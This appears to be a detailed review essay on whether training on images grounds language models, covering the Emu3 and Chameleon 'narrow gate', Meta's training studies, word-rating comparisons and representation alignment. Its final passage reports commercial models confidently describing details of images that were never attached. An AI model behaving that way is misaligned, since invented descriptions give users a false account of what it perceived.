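In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that Emu3 represents words and image codes differently, even though it treats them alike when predicting. They studied Emu3 and Chameleon, an earlier model from Meta that also learned from scratch to predict text and image codes, and compared them with four models built on already trained language models, including LLaVA-OneVision, a later version of LLaVA. Emu3 existed only in its two specialised versions, so they fine-tuned the image-generating one to handle both tasks.

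In Chameleon, image and text vectors were almost at right angles in every layer, with a typical cosine similarity below 0.10. In Emu3, the similarity fell from about 0.2 to 0, while in LLaVA it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. When Serra and colleagues grouped similar vectors, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text, but LLaVA's later layers had mixed groups.

Chameleon and Emu3 can describe pictures, so information must still pass from the image to the text. In both models, much of it passes through the marker that closes the image. This marker comes after all the image codes, so attention can gather information from them at the marker's position, where the text that follows can access it. To test this, Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending either to the marker alone or to all the image positions before it, leaving the marker available. Higher scores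 are better.

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon 7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon could barely write captions without the marker, whereas LLaVA lost almost nothing. Serra and colleagues conclude that the marker matters more than all the other image positions together in both Chameleon and Emu3, but Emu3's answers to questions suffered more when the image positions were blocked. Perhaps one vector can hold enough for a caption, while a question about a small detail needs the part of the image that shows it. LLaVA scored zero on questions when its image positions were blocked, but two of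 the other models, Pixtral and VILA-U, still scored 0.37 and 0.39. Some questions can be answered without the picture, so blocking may have disrupted LLaVA's output as well as hiding the image.

In another experiment, Serra and colleagues gave a model a picture of one animal, such as an alligator, and replaced the marker's vector with the one from a picture of another, such as a camel. They then had the model complete "This animal is a". When they made the replacement in a suitable layer, the second animal became more probable than the first in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same change had no measurable effect on LLaVA. The marker's vector therefore helps to cause the answer in Chameleon and Emu3.

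A shared objective is therefore not enough to give a model shared representations of images and words. It isn't necessary either, because LLaVA's representations mix even though its loss covers only text. Shukor and Cord's results suggest that separate vectors can still depend on the same weights, so Emu3 may share more between images and text than these similarities show.

Training a model to predict image codes isn't enough to create the gate either. Janus and VILA-U are also trained to predict image tokens, but in both, image information reaches the text through many positions. Janus is the weaker counterexample because it processes the images it describes separately from those it generates. Both models also started from an already trained language model, and VILA-U's codes rely on an encoder trained with text. Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate results from a combination of predicting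 images, training from scratch and using codes for low-level visual detail. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three features, so comparing the six model families can't separate the effects of each feature.

Fine-tuning can also remove the gate without changing the objective. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the marker from the text. Afterwards, the models did almost as well without the marker as with it, because the information now reached the text through other image positions. Fine-tuning on the same examples with the marker visible left the gate in place.

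## Meta's experiments in training with and without images

Comparing finished models such as LLaVA and Emu3 can't show what the images contributed, because the models also differ in size, text data and starting point. LLaVA's language model, for instance, was trained on a great deal of text about dogs before it was given any pictures of them. Researchers at Meta avoided this problem in two studies by training dozens of models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) followed in August. The studies aren't fully independent, since they use the same basic design and Junlin Han worked on both.

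### One network with two losses

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Transfusion* to avoid the information lost when images are turned into codes. Each image enters the network as a grid of vectors that can take any value, placed in the same sequence as the text tokens. Transfusion needed about a fifth of the computation that Chameleon's code-based method needed to write captions equally well. It also needed 50% to 60% of the computation to predict plain text equally well, although the Chameleon models also had some changes meant to keep training stable.

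For text, the network has the usual next-token loss, L_text. For images, there is no list of possible values over which to spread probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used diffusion, in which the network learns to predict the noise that someone has mixed into a picture. Both later studies use a close relative called flow matching. Let z₀ be the vectors of a real picture and ε random noise of the same size. For each picture, the training procedure picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and forms the mixture

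z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

This is pure noise at t = 0 and the real picture at t = 1. The values in between lie on a straight line, and the direction from the noise to the picture is z₀ − ε. The network receives the mixture, the value of t, and any text and pictures from earlier in the sequence. Its output v is a guess at the direction, and the loss is the squared error:

L_image = ‖v − (z₀ − ε)‖²

Suppose a picture were a single number, 0.8, and the noise were −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct direction is 1.2. Moving from −0.1 in that direction for the remaining 0.75 units of time leads to 0.8, the original picture. If the network outputs 1.0 instead of 1.2, the loss is 0.04.

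The network usually can't identify the picture in the mixture, especially when the mixture is mostly noise. The guess with the lowest expected loss is the average direction over all the pictures and noise that could have produced the mixture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps, computing a new direction each time. The first steps lead towards a blur of everything that fits the caption, and later ones settle on a particular picture. If the network had learned the averages exactly and took small enough steps, it would generate each kind of picture as often as it follows such a caption in the training data. But both studies exaggerate the caption's influence during generation, so the pictures they score don't quite follow the learned distribution.

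Flow matching is still prediction in the sense that the network has to infer missing data from the data it receives, and what it learns amounts to a model of which pictures are likely in a given context. But it isn't next-token prediction. The model never outputs a probability for an image patch, and it changes all the patches of a picture together, with each patch able to attend to all the others. Only the order of whole items remains, so a caption or a video frame depends on the items before it. The total loss is also harder to interpret than Emu3's. By default, Tong and colleagues used

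L = L_text + 3 L_image

which adds squared errors to negative log probabilities. Even without the factor of 3, the sum wouldn't measure how improbable the model finds a captioned picture.

In most of the experiments, the Transformer is trained from scratch, but the image vectors come from SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder that had already learned from images paired with text. Tong and colleagues found that a simple classifier could name the main object in a photograph with 12.8% accuracy from SigLIP 2's first layer and 86.3% from its last, while the typical error in a picture reconstructed from those layers grew from roughly 8 to 23 steps on the 255-step colour scale. The Transformer therefore learns to predict features that contain a lot of information about what a picture shows and less about its exact appearance. Tong and colleagues also trained a model on raw pixels, without the encoder. It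 predicted text about as well as the other models and answered questions about images only somewhat worse.

Both studies usually give text and image tokens separate feed-forward layers but shared attention layers. Unlike an attention layer, a feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position on its own. Separating the feed-forward layers lowered perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised a score for how well generated pictures matched detailed prompts from 0.45 to 0.47. It also increased the model from 1.5 billion parameters to 2.3 billion, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity, although each token still uses only 1.5 billion.

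Tong and colleagues then gave each layer of the network 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that learned which 16 to use for each token. Most experts came to specialise in text. The model used largely the same experts to describe pictures as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The experts therefore seem to specialise more by the type of data than by whether the model is describing pictures or generating them.

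### The same text, with and without pictures

For the main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. They measured perplexity on held-out web text from DCLM, the collection used for training, and on Notes, an in-house collection that differs more from the training text.

Adding video without captions or transcripts gave slightly lower perplexity on DCLM than text alone. Adding captioned images from the web gave the highest perplexity of all the mixtures, and a combination of video, captioned images and navigation data did slightly worse than text alone. The mixtures ranked similarly on Notes, but all did a little worse there relative to the text-only model.

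Tong and colleagues blame the captions for the damage. Image captions don't read like ordinary web pages, so training on many of them shifts a model's predictions about text. To check this, they used another model to turn samples of text into vectors, then measured the distance between the average caption and the average DCLM text. It was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for captions from the picture agency Shutterstock and 0.286 for captions written by an AI model. The two more distant sources also raised perplexity more, especially on Notes. Three sources are few, and they differ in their pictures as well as their captions. But the result for video supports the explanation, because video added pictures without adding text. Training a model on the captions without their pictures would be a more direct test.

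A separate set of experiments compared models trained with equal amounts of computation. At 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the perplexities were:

| Model | Test text | Trained on text only | Trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | DCLM | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary network | Notes | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Network with experts | DCLM | 12.0 | 12.3 |

Images seem to help a little in one architecture and hurt a little in the other. The difference between 13.6 and 13.3 is only about 0.02 in average loss per token. At this scale, a model that also learns to predict images predicts text about as well as one that doesn't.

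That result is useful for building such models, but it doesn't show whether the pictures connected the model's words to the things they describe. Perplexity only measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict most web text without knowing what a kennel looks like. It could learn a lot about kennels from video without its score changing much. Its score could also improve for reasons unrelated to what the pictures show.

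*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* contains an example of the second possibility. Meta's researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and varied only the kind of image. Compared with training on the text alone, adding natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and adding video raised it by 0.052. Pictures of random noise lowered it by 0.183, and pictures filled with a single colour lowered it by 0.211. Single-colour pictures can't teach a model anything about the subjects of web pages, so their effect must come from how the extra training changes the shared weights. The gain from these pictures is close in size to the one Tong and colleagues got from real images.

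The effect depends on which weights the two kinds of data share. The single-colour pictures helped text prediction when text and images had separate feed-forward layers but shared attention. When they shared all weights, perplexity was 0.272 higher than with text alone, and when they shared almost none, the effect disappeared. In a control, the network processed the second kind of data, but training ignored its errors on that data. The results were close to those of models trained on one kind, so merely processing the blank pictures doesn't explain why they helped.

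The two studies got slightly different results for video, which lowered perplexity in one and raised it in the other. They used different collections, and Tong and colleagues trained for about ten times as long.

### Finding a way by predicting pictures

Predicting what a robot's camera will show after the robot moves is a more direct test of what a model has learned from video. Tong and colleagues trained models on recordings from cameras on moving robots. Each example contained four frames, a movement written as ordinary numbers in text, and the frame that followed.

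At test time, the model received the current view and a picture of a goal. A planning program proposed 120 sequences of movements, each lasting two seconds, and the model predicted the frames each would produce. The program kept the five sequences whose last predicted frames best matched the goal picture and averaged them. Tong and colleagues scored the averaged sequence by its distance from the path the robot had actually taken.

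Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of robot recordings produced better plans than doubling the robot recordings. Captioned images and even plain text also helped, but less. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, plans stopped improving once robot recordings made up about 1% of the training data. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its planning ability from general training and needs the robot recordings mainly to learn the format.

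The model's other training data was closer to the task than the 1% figure suggests. As Tong and colleagues reduced the share of robot recordings, they made up part of the difference with ordinary videos that another AI model had annotated with descriptions of physical actions. The training therefore still included many examples of an action followed by its visible result. Tong and colleagues also show the model following commands such as "get out of the shadow!", but only in selected examples.

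Even so, this test is better evidence about the claim than text perplexity. To choose a path, the model has to predict different pictures for a left turn and a right turn from the same starting view, and the robot's recorded movement provides a check on the choice. A model that had learned only which scenes commonly appear together would be of little use for planning. But the test measures agreement with recordings. No robot followed the plans, so the test could not show whether one would hit obstacles that the model had failed to predict.

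### Which kind of training helps which

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* separates three abilities: predicting text, understanding images (predicting text from an image), and generating images from text. Meta's researchers held training for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens for another.

Adding text improved both image understanding and image generation. Adding image understanding improved image generation but slightly lowered scores on language tests, a drop the researchers again attribute to the style of captions. Adding image generation had no clear effect on language or image understanding.

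In these experiments, models that received more data also trained for longer. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the benefits of text, because a similar amount of extra image generation brought no comparable gain. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of data with a fixed total of one trillion tokens, which gives a fairer comparison. Some of the results were:

| Text / understanding / generation | Text perplexity | Questions about images (%) | Match with detailed prompts | Image loss |
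|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45% | 19.27 | 32.7 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| 50 / 5 / 45% | 16.05 | 35.0 | 0.358 | 0.279 |
| 50 / 25 / 25% | 15.98 | 37.0 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| 50 / 45 / 5% | 16.03 | 37.8 | 0.392 | 0.293 |
| 70 / 25 / 5% | 15.68 | 38.5 | 0.450 | 0.287 |
| 90 / 5 / 5% | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.336 | 0.289 |

When the share of text in the training data rose from 10% to 50%, with the rest split evenly between image generation and image understanding, the model's score on questions about images rose from 32.7% to 37.0%, even though it trained on far fewer image tokens. With text fixed at 50%, replacing most of the image generation data with image understanding data hardly changed text perplexity, so any harm to language must be small.

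The researchers fixed the random seed at 0, so every model started from the same random state and each result comes from a single run. Small differences may therefore be chance. For example, with text at 50%, the score for matching prompts fell from 0.401 to 0.370 and then rose to 0.390 as the share of image understanding rose from 10% to 15% and then 20%, a dip that the design gives no reason to expect.

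The researchers recommend the 70 / 25 / 5 mixture and describe image generation as very data-efficient. That holds for producing pictures that match their prompts, but less so for prediction. In a larger comparison with 13.5-billion-parameter models and two trillion tokens, the recommended mixture produced better-matching pictures than a mixture with five times as much training in generation. Yet its image loss was higher, at 0.272 compared with 0.261, which means it was worse at predicting the pictures in its data.

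Adding text lowered the loss even on images that came without captions, and the researchers take this as support for the hypothesis that models of different kinds of data converge on similar representations. But another of their experiments suggests that the benefit need not come from information about the world in the text. They paired photographs with artificial text in which every word was a single letter repeated a few times, and this lowered the image loss more than real web text did, though it contains no information about what photographs show. Real text may still contribute something more, particularly to questions that need background knowledge, but a lower image loss isn't enough to show that it does.

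### A model that can name yellow but can't draw it

Meta's researchers generated about a million simple scenes of coloured shapes, with captions and questions, because photographs and captions contain too many overlapping concepts to isolate exactly what transfers from one ability to another. A program laid out each scene, so the researchers knew every object's colour, shape, size and position, and could remove a single concept from one part of the training data.

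In one experiment, the model trained on pictures with yellow objects when it described scenes or answered questions, but never when it generated images. The researchers then asked it to generate a yellow triangle. In the reverse experiment, the model generated yellow objects during training but never described them or answered questions about them. The researchers compared both models with one that had trained on yellow objects in both kinds of task and one that had never trained on them.

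Neither colours nor shapes transferred in either direction. The model that could name yellow drew it no better than a model with no experience of yellow, and the model that could draw yellow couldn't name it in a picture. But a model that had learned about spatial relations, sizes or numbers of objects only by describing them was better at generating them than a model with no experience of them. Learning to generate images improved understanding only for counting, and only slightly. That improvement may be due to chance, because each concept had just 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

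The difference may arise because the model can generate a scene with four objects by reusing objects it has generated before, whereas yellow requires image vectors it never had to produce. The researchers' explanation is that relations and numbers are more abstract than colours and shapes.

They then added the missing concept to the training data and measured how quickly the models learned it. A model that had generated the missing colours and shapes learned to answer questions about them much faster than one that hadn't, with an average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher during this training. But having named colours gave a model no advantage in learning to generate them, and having named shapes gave it only a small one.

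This complicates the idea that a joint model has one body of knowledge about text and images. These models learned the link between a word and the look of a thing in one direction without learning it in the other, even though both tasks used the same network. In an ideal joint model, the link would work in both directions. Learning to generate images did teach the models something useful that a little more training could connect to answers, but a test given only before that training would not have shown it. The scenes were very simple, though, and a model trained on millions of varied photographs might learn colours in a way that transfers better.

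### Adding vision late

Most vision-language models, including LLaVA, are trained on text first and images later. To find out whether the order matters, Meta's researchers trained each model on one trillion tokens, but began with 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text. The rest was half text and half images. The later they introduced images, the worse the model was at generating images and at answering most kinds of questions about images, while its language scores improved slightly and then levelled off.

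In this experiment, models that started training on images later also received less image training overall. The model trained on images from the beginning received about 500 billion image tokens, while the one that started latest received only 100 billion. The decline may therefore reflect the amount of visual training as much as its timing.

The larger models provide a better comparison. One trained on text and images throughout. Another received its first images after 60% of the training, then trained on a higher proportion of them, so that both models trained on the same total amount of image data. The early model answered 41.4% of image questions correctly on average and the late one 40.7%. The late model did better on questions about charts and text in pictures, 26.2% to 25.2%, and slightly better on one test of image generation. The timing of the images may matter, but the effect is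 much smaller here than the first experiment suggests.

The late model was also worse at language, which is odd because a longer start on text had helped before. Perhaps so many images in the last part of its training left little room for text. The researchers don't explain how they fitted the images in. Images made up one trillion of the two trillion tokens, but the last 40% of training would hold only 800 billion tokens at the normal rate.

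They also cite earlier work on scaling, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025), as support for starting to train on images early. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* compares "early" and "late" fusion, which differ in whether images pass through a separate encoder before they reach the main network. Shukor and colleagues found that early fusion did better in all the models they trained, though the gap shrank as the models grew. But both kinds of model train on images from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about when training on images should begin.

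To see how starting image training late affects the inside of the network, Meta's researchers took five models that had trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half of them images. All five began this stage with new, random feed-forward layers for images. The more text a model had already trained on, the smaller the outputs of those layers became. When models with more prior text described a picture, their text positions also directed a smaller share of their attention to the image and more to the surrounding text. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and conclude that such a model relies on its language prior, meaning what it predicts from the text alone.

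Because the models had equal amounts of visual training, this is stronger evidence than the first timing experiment, but neither measurement directly shows how much the answers depend on the picture. A layer with small outputs can still change an answer, and a well-trained language model may need less attention to extract the same information. Serra and colleagues came closer with Chameleon and Emu3 by blocking or replacing image information and recording what happened to the output. Vision laziness could be tested similarly by keeping the question fixed, changing the picture, and checking whether models that started visual training late change their answers less often.

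## Comparing what text-only and image-trained models learn about words

Training on images could change how a model represents words, which might affect its answers even in a text-only conversation. For example, a model that has learned to caption thousands of photographs of dogs might represent the word "dog" differently from one trained only on text. According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, if researchers can't measure any difference between a text-only model's concepts and a grounded model's, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters for the question at hand. If they do find a difference, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind, and data from people should eventually show which is better.

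### Rating words by smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of thousands of English words with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images.

The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general features, of which Xu and colleagues used seven: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal, dominance, size, association with a gender, concreteness, and how easy the thing is to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The senses were sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of what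 is happening inside the body. A rater might say how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or by moving their torso. Xu and colleagues used 5,553 words for the general features, and the 4,442 words that appear in both collections for the senses and body actions.

The models' responses to the Lancaster questions stated that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings show what a model has learned about human experience, not that it has such experience.

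They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For most of the general features, the correlation between a model's ratings and the average human ratings was above 0.5. For valence, it was 0.78 for PaLM, 0.87 for Gemini, 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were lower overall for the senses and for movement, although GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

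People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. This table counts the features on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Trained on images | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
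| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A third analysis looked at which words the ratings place close together. Pasta, for instance, is closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. Xu and colleagues combined the sensory ratings to compute the distance between every pair of words, then correlated each model's distances with a person's, and did the same for the general features and for movement. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the general features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was about 0.24 lower for the senses and lower by about the same amount for movement. So both families were weaker on movement than on the general features, but only the OpenAI models were clearly worse on movement than on the senses.

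Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in movement. Writers may seldom describe which muscles an action uses, or knowledge of actions may depend on having performed them. They mention that damage to the brain's motor areas impairs people's processing of action words, which favours the second explanation, but the ratings don't show which is right. If the first is right, training a multimodal model on more text or well-annotated video could fill the gap. If the second is right, adding photographs won't fill it, because a photograph of someone lifting a box doesn't show how hard the box was to lift.

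### How much of GPT-4's advantage comes from images?

To estimate the effect of images, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with sight in the human ratings. Imageability correlates strongly (0.69), while taste has almost no correlation (0.01). GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features closest to sight, and closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was about 26%. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts.

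Comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of training on images very well, though, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. In the individual comparisons, GPT-4 improved more on taste than on sight. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste fell 2.79 standard deviations short of people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's fell only 0.05 short. On sight, GPT-3.5 fell 1.44 short and GPT-4 did 0.47 better than people. A model may learn something about taste from pictures of food, but it would be surprising if it learned more from them about taste than about sight. GPT-4 being a better model in general seems a more likely explanation for much of the change.

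Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory and motor features. DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without training on images.

The models may also have memorised the human ratings, since both collections were public and could have been in the training data. Xu and colleagues checked the models against other ratings and mostly found similar agreement, but those ratings were public too.

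### Pairs of models with and without images

A better comparison uses two models that are as similar as possible. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) compares two early multimodal models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT, with versions trained on the same transcripts or captions without the video or pictures. One test included questions such as whether to rub furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball to remove its gloss. In the most favourable set-up, training with pictures raised VisualBERT's accuracy from 58.6% to 61.7%, and training with video raised VideoBERT's from 62.4% to 63.7%. In another set-up, video slightly lowered VideoBERT's score. On tests of how a model represents sentence structure, the differences were around half a percentage point.

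The version of VideoBERT trained only on transcripts also did about two points better on the furniture test than the original BERT, a text-only model trained on more general writing. Someone who compared the original BERT only with a model trained on both transcripts and video could easily have attributed this improvement to the video. Yun and colleagues concluded only that the methods of the time had not shown much benefit from grounding, not that grounding is unimportant. Their models had fewer than 130 million parameters, and VideoBERT's videos were all about cooking.

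More recent studies use much larger models but have less control over the training. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared two sizes of Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 with their Llama 3.2 Vision counterparts, which add an image encoder and cross-attention layers, as Flamingo does. They gave all the models only text. Across seven sets of questions, the smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly and its text-only counterpart 68.0%. For the larger pair, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The advantage was greatest for questions with the most concrete words, such as "apple" as opposed to "justice". Llama 3.2 Vision's ratings of word concreteness were also slightly closer to people's.

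Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to visual training. However, Meta wrote in its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" while training the vision layers, so that the model would keep its abilities with text. The added cross-attention layers have no effect unless there is an image. A text-only question should therefore pass through the same weights in both models and get much the same answer. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* reports improvements on text benchmarks but calls them slight. The gap of nearly ten points is probably due to something other than what the vision layers learned from pictures.

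Part of the gap may come from the format of the questions. Each question on PIQA, the test that includes the furniture question, has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The smaller text-only Llama scored 35.3%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form, while the vision model scored 71.9%. Without PIQA, the overall gap for the smaller pair falls from 9.5 points to about 7.1. PIQA is about everyday objects, so it may also contribute to the larger advantage on concrete questions.

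*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models, in seven pairs that included LLaVA-1.5 and its language model, Vicuna. A program turned records of what photographs contain into written descriptions, such as one that mentions a dog on a yellow surfboard. The models then had to say whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it answered this correctly, along with four similar questions about categories that don't include dogs, such as fruit. The image-trained model did better in every pair except LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, even though the test contained no images.

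Qin and colleagues found little evidence for one explanation, that images improve a model's knowledge of categories. When they asked models directly about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the text-only and image-trained models in most pairs did about equally well. They also compared how the models' output vectors arrange words into hierarchies, such as dog, canine and mammal, and found correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in each pair.

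Qin and colleagues did find a difference in how one pair, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, used this knowledge. A simple classifier could more easily tell questions that named a correct category from those that named a wrong one when it used the image-trained model's representations. The image-trained model also did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. This link between visual similarity and performance was weaker in the text-only model and not distinguishable from chance. They conclude that visual training mainly helps a model apply knowledge it already has.

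Practice could also explain much of this. Vision-language models train on many questions about what a scene contains, and these questions resemble the test. Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions and found that most of the image-trained models then did little better than chance, so they had not simply memorised the answers. But practice could still have made them better at this kind of question. Yun and colleagues' method would help test this, by training another copy of the language model on the same questions, with written descriptions in place of the pictures, and checking whether it improves as much.

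### Perceptual structure in text

If images add so little to what models know about words, one reason may be that text already contains much of the same information. Xu and colleagues cite studies of people born blind whose understanding of colour words resembles that of sighted people. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes earlier work that found traces of perceptual experience in word vectors learned only from which words occur together.

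Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their representations converge, even if one model trains on text and another on images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that predicts either kind well enough has to represent the world that produced them.

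To test this, Huh and colleagues needed to compare vectors from networks that may not even use vectors of the same length. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and compared which items each model placed close together. For each item i, let Aᵢ be its k nearest neighbours in one model and Bᵢ its k nearest neighbours in the other. With n items, the alignment score is

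(1/n) × (|A₁ ∩ B₁|/k + … + |Aₙ ∩ Bₙ|/k)

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of neighbours the two models share. Here is a made-up example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

| Item | Neighbours in the language model | Neighbours in the vision model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, kennel | dog, shed | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | kennel, wolf | wolf, shed | 1 of 2 |
| Kennel | dog, shed | shed, car | 1 of 2 |
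| Shed | kennel, dog | kennel, car | 1 of 2 |
| Car | shed, kennel | kennel, shed | 2 of 2 |

The language model places the kennel next to the dog because people write about them together, while the vision model places it next to the shed because the two look alike. The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above the expected score if one model chose its neighbours at random, k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5.

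Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better tended to align more closely with vision models. The highest scores were around 0.16, meaning that on average the models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand items. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is mostly noise or a sign of important differences.

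Later work has weakened the case for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After correcting for this, they found that much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but that models still placed the same items close together. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that alignment fell considerably when they compared millions of items instead of about a thousand, and that newer language models did not continue the trend towards closer alignment with vision.

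The test requires finer distinctions as the number of items grows. In a set of a thousand varied pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may be any other animals, and two models can agree on them if both separate animals from vehicles. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours are other dogs, and the models have to agree on which dogs are most alike. The language model can't determine this from a caption that contains only "a dog on the grass".

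The amount of visual information a text-only model uses can also depend on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked text-only models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. Asking them to imagine seeing it brought their representations closer to those of a vision model, and asking them to imagine hearing it brought them closer to those of a model trained on sound. The models had no picture or recording, so they had apparently learned from text which details go with seeing and which with hearing, and the instruction made them use the relevant ones.

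*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examined which text best prepares a model for images. Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, then added image encoders and tested the models on questions about pictures. Code, mathematics and other text rich in reasoning did most to improve later reasoning about images. Text that describes how things look was important too, but adding more of it soon stopped helping. The ability to recognise what is in a picture came from broad mixtures of text, and it depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and the visual training. This suggests that much of what transfers from text to images is general reasoning skill. Meta also found that even strings of repeated letters can lower a model's image loss, so the benefits of text may not all come from descriptions of the visible world.

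Text also seems to prepare quite different language models about equally well for image input, since Lee and colleagues got nearly identical results when they connected their image encoder to two unrelated frozen models. But the encoder and projector supplied the visual concepts, so these results don't show how much either language model already knew about what dogs look like.

### What similarity can show about grounding

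These results are evidence that a text-only model learns more than facts about words. People write about a world they can see, and they use "wolf" and "dog" in similar contexts partly because the animals are similar, so a model that learns those contexts also learns something about the animals.

But an alignment score compares only relations within each model. In the example above, it reflects that both models place the wolf near the dog. The experimenter matches the captions to the pictures, so the score would be the same whether or not the language model could pick out a dog in a photograph. The score therefore can't establish referential grounding, which is the link between the word and the animal. However, a model whose concepts are related to each other as things in the world are may need less additional training to make that link.

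Ratings have a similar limitation. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which researchers fine-tuned language models on part of the Lancaster Norms and considerably improved their sensory and motor ratings. The models had never smelled or lifted anything, but they had learned from people's reports how people associate words with such experiences. High agreement with human ratings is therefore poor evidence of sensorimotor grounding. Low agreement doesn't rule out grounding either, since a model with a camera could represent visual input in useful ways and still be bad at predicting people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

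## Answers about images that were never shown

The simplest way to check whether an answer depends on a picture is to remove it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Mirage* (2026) with commercial models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, floor plans and handwriting. On average, every model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Teaching notes from the University of Virginia give averages of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

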